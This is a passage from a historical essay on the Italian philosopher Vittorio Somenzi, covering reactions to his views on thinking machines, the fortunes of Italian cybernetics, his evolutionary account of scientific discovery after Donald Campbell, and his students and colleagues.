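Guido Calogero (1904–1986) trained in the school of the elder Gentile. *L'Unità*'s *Calogero, teorico della «società giusta»* (1998) presents him as an early theorist of liberal socialism and of an ethics based on dialogue. He gave his view of machines in a lecture in Geneva in September 1965, later published as "L'uomo, la macchina e lo schiavo" ("Man, the Machine and the Slave"). He argued that thinking machines would matter to philosophers once they raised a moral problem, which they would do when they could suffer or enjoy themselves and talk with people. Until then, he thought, philosophers should stop asking whether an automaton reasons. He mocked them for secretly fearing that it might be cleverer than they were, and for sighing with satisfied pride when they thought they had proved it unintelligent.

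Somenzi cited the lecture as evidence that philosophers had no prejudice against thinking machines. Calogero replied that the summary was accurate, but not perfectly, because a philosopher might also study such machines to learn something about his own thinking. As chairman of the last session, he took up a distinction Somenzi had just drawn between making more efficient machines and creating individuals like ourselves. He called existing computers very fast brutes and saw no reason to fear that they would overpower people. But he did not think the dream of an artificial human being was empty. If anyone made one, it would have rights, and its makers could no longer use it as a mere automaton but would have to ask it what it wanted.

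So Calogero was hardly an opponent of machine intelligence, but he and Somenzi differed over what the important question was. Somenzi thought it was whether automata can model and eventually match mental work, which researchers can test by building them, while Calogero thought it was how people ought to treat a being that can suffer and reply. Calogero's question would remain even if Somenzi were right, because a machine that matched human calculation in every respect might still feel nothing, and Somenzi's argument about information gives no way of telling. Fabio Sterpetti, a scholar at their old university, spoke on Somenzi's philosophy of mind in light of this comparison at the workshop *Guido Calogero filosofo, quarant'anni dopo* on 21 May 2026 (Sapienza, 2026).

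Guzzo's opposition was stronger. He warned against the "unhealthy pride" of people who think themselves masters of the universe, and he rejected both the worship and the condemnation of machines. Going back to the Greek words for device and skill, he treated computers as the latest in a long line of clever human products, whereas Somenzi's whole case was that they were something new. Pogliano remarks that perhaps only the name Gentile linked the two men, Guzzo through the father and Somenzi through the son.

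The scientists who joined the debate were cautious. The physicist Marcello Conversi thought it too early to say whether anyone could build a machine that deserved the name "Adam II", which Ceccato had given his own machine. Giovanni Polvani, another physicist, saw an insurmountable difference in scale between the parts of the brain and those of a computer. He thought one could compare them only by their usefulness to people. The Jesuit Roberto Busa, who was using a computer to index the works of Thomas Aquinas, said his only regret about thinking machines was that nobody could make one. He also insisted that there is a force that is spirit and not matter.

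Pogliano classified the 72 papers written for the congress by how far they agreed with Somenzi. He counted 12 in agreement, 24 critical, 27 opposed and 9 that he could not classify. The count suggests that only a small minority of Italian philosophers shared Somenzi's views, although few of the writers were leading figures and the classification is Pogliano's own.

### *La fisica della mente*

Boringhieri published the second anthology, *La fisica della mente* (Lashley 1969), two years after the congress. It is longer than the first, at 364 illustrated pages, and sellers list it under the American psychologist Karl Lashley. Lashley had trained rats to run mazes and then removed parts of their cerebral cortex. How badly they forgot the maze depended more on how much cortex he removed than on which part, so he concluded that such memories have no single location. He later argued that people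 speak and play music too fast for each movement to trigger the next, so the brain must plan the sequence in advance. He presented that argument at the 1948 conference in Pasadena, California, where von Neumann described his self-reproducing automaton.

According to Veronesi, both anthologies made a great impression outside the universities too.

A "physics of the mind" may seem to conflict with the formalism that Somenzi had defended at Pisa, in which the form of a process matters and its material does not. One way to reconcile them is that a scientist who wants to know the form of human thinking has to study the brain, even if other materials could also carry that form. This argument is a reconstruction, and Somenzi is not recorded as making it. He stayed interested in the question. A library list from the Università di Padova includes a 1983 book by Giacomo Gava on the theory that mental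 states are identical with brain states, with a preface by Somenzi, though writing the preface did not commit him to the theory.

### Why cybernetics ran into difficulty

By the late 1970s Italian universities were using the word "cybernetics" less and less. Somenzi wrote the entry on cybernetics for the fourth appendix of the Treccani encyclopedia, which covers 1961–1978. According to de Luca, Somenzi blamed the field's difficulties partly on its being too interdisciplinary. De Luca adds, apparently still following Somenzi, that only figures such as Turing, von Neumann and Wiener knew enough mathematics and logic to deal with physics, electronics, genetics, psychology, economics and linguistics together. Universities trained specialists, and few people could work full time on a subject spread over so many departments.

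De Luca himself thinks the programme was too ambitious and produced little on its main problem, how the brain carries out higher mental functions. Scientists still had no theory of information suited to living things, and nobody could build a mechanism into a machine without first understanding it. Better training might have helped if Somenzi was right, but in de Luca's view even a new generation of scientists like von Neumann would have lacked the necessary biology.

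The Naples group to which de Luca belonged had avoided Somenzi's difficulty. Physicists, chemists, mathematicians, logicians, engineers and biologists met there every week to discuss one another's projects, so nobody had to master everything. This group also fell short of explaining intelligence, which favours de Luca's view. Termini, another member of the Naples school, considers the mixture of disciplines a strength and calls cybernetics an unfinished paradigm.

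### Work with Roberto Cordeschi

Somenzi's main collaborator in this field was Roberto Cordeschi, a younger philosopher of science who was writing about Aristotle's logic at Rome's Institute of Philosophy around 1966. Together they edited a new version of the 1965 anthology. *Roberto Cordeschi. Biographical note and list of publications* dates it to 1994, but Italian scholars also cite a 1986 edition, so the 1994 volume is probably a reissue. It has a new subtitle, *Origini dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("Origins of Artificial Intelligence"), and a 38-page essay by Cordeschi on mechanistic studies of the mind. The subtitle presents texts that were part of a current debate in 1965 as the early history of an established field.

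Cordeschi took that history further back in *La scoperta dell'artificiale* (1998), published in English as *The Discovery of the Artificial* in 2002. Varzi begins his review, *Storie di macchine*, with the "mechanical dog" that the American engineers John Hammond and Benjamin Miessner designed in 1912. It was a box on three wheels with two lenses at the front, and steered towards a light. Biologists discussed whether insects flew to lamps by the same mechanism. Cordeschi argued that scientists were using machines to test explanations of behaviour decades before Wiener named cybernetics.

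In 1997 the Italian Philosophical Society returned to the theme of the Pisa congress at a meeting in Bari. *L'Unità*'s *La macchina computa, dunque pensa* (1997) quotes the philosopher Enrico Berti, who said that people no longer worried about proving man superior to the machine. Several speakers thought that brain science had taught them more about the mind than artificial intelligence had. Cordeschi said that advances in biology had made it necessary to define "natural" and "artificial" more precisely. He and Somenzi published an essay on the two terms in the proceedings. The newspaper's obituary of Ceccato, on the same page as the article, names Somenzi as his co-founder of both *Methodos* and Italian cybernetics.

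Between 2005 and 2013 Cordeschi published three papers on the dangers of intelligent machines in war, including one on how far people can rely on the automatic decisions of robot weapons. Miessner had already predicted that the mechanical dog would become a weapon. Cordeschi's memoir of Somenzi, "In ricordo di Vittorio Somenzi", appeared on the Italian philosophy website SWIF and is dated 2003, so he must have written it within a month of Somenzi's death.

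## Evolution, scientific discovery and his students

By the 1970s Somenzi was working on evolution as much as on machines. In 1973 he edited *L'evoluzionismo*, which the Wellcome Collection's catalogue describes as an anthology of Lamarck, Darwin, Huxley and Haeckel with essays by later scholars. He also followed ethology, the study of how animals behave in natural conditions. In April 1979 he presented an account in Mantua of how scientists make discoveries, which drew on evolution, ethology and cybernetics.

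### The Mantua lecture

The lecture was one of ten on philosophy, science and society in the twentieth century. The organisers announced it as "The Epistemological Problems Posed by Cybernetics", and Somenzi added evolution and ethology to the title when he wrote it up for the proceedings. Veronesi summarises both versions. In the talk, Somenzi began with the two halves of the brain and then discussed sudden insight. He added a theory of selection in the written text.

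A digital computer works step by step on separate symbols, such as 0 and 1. An analogue device represents one quantity by another that varies continuously, as a mercury thermometer represents temperature by the height of its column. Somenzi explained that researchers had for some time assigned logic and language to the left hemisphere of the brain, and the recognition of images and music to the right. On that view, the left hemisphere resembles a digital computer and the right an analogue device, which follows rhythms and resemblances rather than calculating. Later, he said, people had begun to think that the right hemisphere also unconsciously produced flashes of insight. These could occur only when the left hemisphere's normal dominance weakened, as it does during sleep or rest.

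Somenzi quoted a quip by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler that discoveries happen in bed, on the bus and in the bath. The bath refers to Archimedes. The German chemist August Kekulé said he had found the structure of benzene while dozing by the fire. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré struggled with a problem for fifteen days, went on an excursion to forget it, and saw the answer while riding an omnibus.

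An earlier episode in Poincaré's own account suits Somenzi's argument better. Poincaré had spent fifteen days trying to prove that functions of a certain kind could not exist. One night, after drinking black coffee, he lay awake and felt ideas collide until pairs locked together, and by morning he had constructed such functions. He supposed that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations, but only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness.

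Stories like these are weak evidence. Nobody counts the similar occasions when no idea came, and Kekulé told his story in 1890, twenty-five years after he published the formula.

### Donald Campbell and blind variation

In the written version Somenzi turned to evolutionary epistemology, the view that knowledge develops as species do, by variation and selection. He drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, the ethologist Konrad Lorenz and above all the American psychologist Donald Campbell (1916–1996). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*, Campbell introduced the term in 1974 but refused to be called the founder because the idea had been appearing for a century or more. Coleman (2002) notes that Campbell regarded Popper as its main advocate at the time.

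The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* distinguishes two programmes under this name. One explains how brains and senses evolved, and the other applies evolutionary models to ideas and scientific theories. Lorenz worked mainly on the first. He argued that the basic categories of perception, which Kant had held to be prior to all experience, are a product of biological evolution. Somenzi's *Presentazione* (2005), published two years after his death, introduces an Italian volume of interviews with Lorenz that also contains Lorenz's reply to Campbell.

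Campbell set out his theory of creative thought in 1960 and repeated it in his last paper, published posthumously in the Konrad Lorenz Institut's *Evolution and Cognition* (1997). The theory requires a source of variations, a consistent test, and a way to keep and reproduce what passes. In nature these are mutation, the environment and heredity, while in a scientist's thinking they are trial ideas, the demands of the problem, and memory. Somenzi concluded that what people take for an act of creation is a process of selection. The scientist notices the one combination that survives but hardly notices the failures.

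A "blind" search, in this sense, can still be systematic. A man who tries the keys on a ring one after another is searching blindly if their order has nothing to do with which key fits. Campbell argued that every real gain in knowledge must be blind in this way, because a result that someone could foresee would add nothing to what was already known. On his view, the ideas that will succeed can't be told apart from those that will fail until they are tested.

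### The lock with five dials

In 1962 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, used the example of a faulty safe to explain how complex things could evolve in the time available. A similar lock with five dials of ten digits each has 100,000 settings. A thief who learns nothing until the lock opens may have to try them all, and on average will try about 50,000. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief needs at most ten tries per dial, or 50 in all, and about 28 on average. A sixth dial would raise the maximum to a million without the clicks, but only to 60 with them.

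The thief guesses just as blindly in both cases, but the click lets him keep a partial result while he works on the rest. This supports Somenzi's emphasis on selection, but it also shows how little the formula "blind variation and selection" explains, since it describes the hopeless search as well as the easy one. A theory of discovery has to explain where the clicks come from. In research, they might be an experiment that half works or a calculation that comes out nearly right. For Poincaré, the sense of beauty provided them.

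Research is also harder than opening the faulty lock. The lock's dials are independent, but changing one part of a theory often upsets another, and a promising partial result may lead nowhere. The thief also knows that a solution exists. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, calls a search among options known to include a solution "elimination". His example is James Watson fitting together models of the four DNA bases, knowing that one of four available arrangements had to work. In "exploration", nobody knows whether any of the options will succeed. Poincaré was exploring when he spent two weeks trying to prove the opposite of what he eventually found.

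### Are scientists' guesses blind?

Many critics reply that scientists do not guess blindly, because training rules out most bad ideas before anyone thinks of them. A modern chemist faced with a strange reaction, for example, would never consider phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning bodies gave off. Simonton, who defends Campbell, counts the psychologist Robert Sternberg and the philosophers Paul Thagard and Maria Kronfeldner among the opponents. Sternberg likened the theory to a conventional religious faith.

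Campbell answered that whatever guides a guess is itself knowledge gained through earlier blind trials. Eyes save an animal from bumping into things, but natural selection produced them from variants that arose without foresight. Similarly, the chemist ignores phlogiston because earlier chemists tested the idea and dropped it. Campbell added that every such shortcut still involves blind trials of its own, in thought instead of movement.

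The first part may well be true, but it doesn't answer the critics, who are talking about the chemist at work today. Her guess is guided, wherever the guidance came from. The second part does answer them. Even a well-trained scientist has to try things whose outcome she cannot foresee, so blindness becomes a matter of degree.

Simonton expresses this in two formulas. He gives an idea three values between 0 and 1: the initial probability *p* that the person thinks of it, its usefulness *u*, and how far the person knows in advance that it is useful, *v*. Its creativity is *c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), and the degree to which it is guided, or "sighted", is *s* = *p* × *u* × *v*. If a useful idea (*u* = 1) has even odds of occurring to someone (*p* = 0.5) and that person half knows that it will work (*v* = 0.5), it scores 0.25 for both creativity and sightedness. If *v* rises to 1, creativity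 falls to zero, as when a student applies the formula for a quadratic equation.

The factor (1 − *v*) makes blindness part of the definition of creativity, so the formula cannot count as evidence that scientists actually discover things this way. Simonton admits that the theory can look like a tautology. The theory also leaves open where the variations come from. He lists nineteen suggested sources, including daydreaming, remote association and systematic search, and says that none works every time. Somenzi's claim that creation is really selection is therefore too strong. Selection explains why a good idea survives, but the theory does not explain how somebody forms it in the first place.

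Selection does not guarantee truth either. Campbell remarked that the same model fitted the independent churches of the Appalachian Bible Belt. It matters whether nature does the selecting, or at least strongly influences it, as when an experiment fails. Erhard Oeser, a Viennese philosopher writing in the same Konrad Lorenz Institut issue, considered talk of theories competing like species a mere metaphor, but he accepted that scientific method develops from the trial and error of all living things. His criticism therefore hardly affects Somenzi's argument, which concerned the thinking of individual scientists.

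### The hemispheres after brain imaging

Later evidence has weakened the comparison of the hemispheres. Language does depend mainly on the left hemisphere in most people, and studies of patients whose hemispheres had been surgically separated had shown differences between the two. But in 2013 Jared Nielsen and colleagues at the University of Utah examined resting brain scans of 1,011 people aged 7 to 29. Particular networks were stronger on one side, but they found no one whose left or right hemisphere was stronger overall.

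Studies of insight have produced mixed results. In 2004 Mark Jung-Beeman and colleagues gave people puzzles such as finding one word that goes with "pine", "crab" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). When the answer came suddenly, part of the right temporal lobe was more active than when people worked it out step by step, and a burst of fast brain waves appeared there about a third of a second before the answer. These findings support a modest version of what Somenzi reported. But in 2010 Arne Dietrich and Riam Kanso reviewed 72 experiments on creativity and insight and found no special link between creative thinking and the right hemisphere as a whole.

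Both hemispheres use digital and analogue processes, so that contrast does not distinguish them either. Von Neumann had already pointed out in *The Computer and the Brain* that nerve impulses look digital while the chemical processes around them are analogue.

Somenzi's selection argument does not depend on the claims about the hemispheres. It requires trials, a test and a memory, which could be anywhere in the brain. Without the hemispheres, he would lose only his explanation of why ideas so often come to people at rest, when the left hemisphere supposedly relaxes its control. He also seems to have separated the two claims himself. L'Unità (1991) printed part of an essay from *La materia pensante* ("Thinking Matter") just before the book came out, and in it he relied on variation and selection and did not use the hemispheres in his argument.

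### Thinking matter

In that essay Somenzi extended chance variation and selection to inorganic matter. He thought they could explain how the first living matter formed, and even how ordered structures such as crystals and galaxies arose. This is hard to accept for galaxies, because Campbell's own conditions for selection include a way to reproduce what passes the test, and galaxies do not reproduce.

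He was also more open about materialism than he had been at Pisa in 1967. He now wrote that relativity and quantum theory had not undermined Darwin's materialism about the brain. He argued that explaining the mind by the brain seems exaggerated only until one traces the brain's history. The explanation retraces, in reverse, the path of evolution from inert matter to life and from animals to people. He sided with the American zoologist Donald Griffin, who took it for granted that consciousness results entirely from events in the nervous system.

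Somenzi concluded that artificial intelligence researchers should start with vision and with the chemical information processing of organisms that have no nerves, rather than with the hardest problems, such as the creativity of human language. At the least, they should keep in mind that work up from simple processes might meet work down from complex ones. The physicist Carlo Rubbia had proposed building an electronic image of the human brain. Somenzi suggested beginning with the cerebellum, which controls balance and fine movement and whose wiring scientists knew well. A good imitation might help robots to stand and walk before they learned to think, so that an artificial *Homo erectus* would come before an artificial *Homo sapiens*. He was right about the order, since Honda's walking robot ASIMO appeared in 2000, about two decades before programs that could converse fluently on almost any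 subject. But ASIMO's engineers relied on the mechanics of balance and did not copy a cerebellum.

### Students and colleagues

Mauro Dorato, now a philosopher of science, was a student when he walked into a classroom and first heard Somenzi. As Veronesi retells it, Somenzi was talking about "sentinel fish", which swim at the edge of a shoal and warn the others of predators. They are more likely to be eaten than the selfish fish in the middle, so they should leave fewer offspring and die out within a few generations, yet they still exist.

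Biologists had an answer by then. According to an article on sociobiology in L'Unità (1980), altruism can evolve when the altruist only appears to lose by it, because relatives share genes. Full siblings, for example, have on average half their genes in common. If a fish loses the chance of one offspring by standing guard, a gene for guarding still spreads when this gives its siblings more than two extra offspring. This works only if the neighbours are relatives, which in a large shoal they often are not. William Hamilton, the biologist who worked out the rule, also suggested another explanation in 1971, that each animal tries to get behind the others and those at the edge have failed. Dorato does not report which explanation Somenzi gave. Dorato had believed that only human beings were capable of altruism, and the lesson impressed him so much that he took all of Somenzi's courses and wrote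 his thesis with him. He later called Somenzi an altruistic fish too, because Somenzi looked after the young people who followed him.

Arturo Carsetti (1940–2024), who taught at Bari and at Tor Vergata in Rome, began applying cybernetics and information theory to living systems under the influence of Somenzi, the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and the biologist Henri Atlan. He edited the journal *La Nuova Critica* from 1984. Carsetti came to think that biology needed a richer theory of information than Claude Shannon's, which measures information without regard to its meaning. Somenzi had based his argument at Pisa on Shannon's concept.

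Six former colleagues and students edited the memorial volume of 2011: Barbara Continenza, Gilberto Corbellini, Roberto Cordeschi, Elena Gagliasso, Carmela Morabito and Massimo Stanzione. They also formed the scientific committee of the conference at Villa Mirafiori, the philosophy department's home in Rome, on 13 and 14 December 2013. According to the programme from Sapienza Università di Roma, they divided his interests among themselves. Stanzione spoke on the path from operationism to evolutionary epistemology, Continenza on evolutionary theory, Gagliasso on the history of science and of art, Morabito on brain and mind, and Cordeschi on cybernetics, artificial intelligence and cognitive science. A second speaker followed each of them. For instance, the zoologist Alessandro Minelli discussed recent attempts to extend evolutionary theory, and Aldo Fasolo discussed the "triumphs and manias"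 of neuroscience. Corbellini gave the conclusions.

Some of them pursued these subjects well beyond Somenzi's own work. Continenza brought out an Italian edition of W. H. Thorpe's history of ethology in 1983. In the journal issue that carried Campbell's last paper, Stanzione compared Campbell's ideas on the evolution of societies with those of the economist Friedrich Hayek and the Marxist Karl Kautsky.

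Nicoletta Valente put Somenzi's papers at Sapienza in order, and his books form the Fondo Somenzi in Tor Vergata's humanities library.
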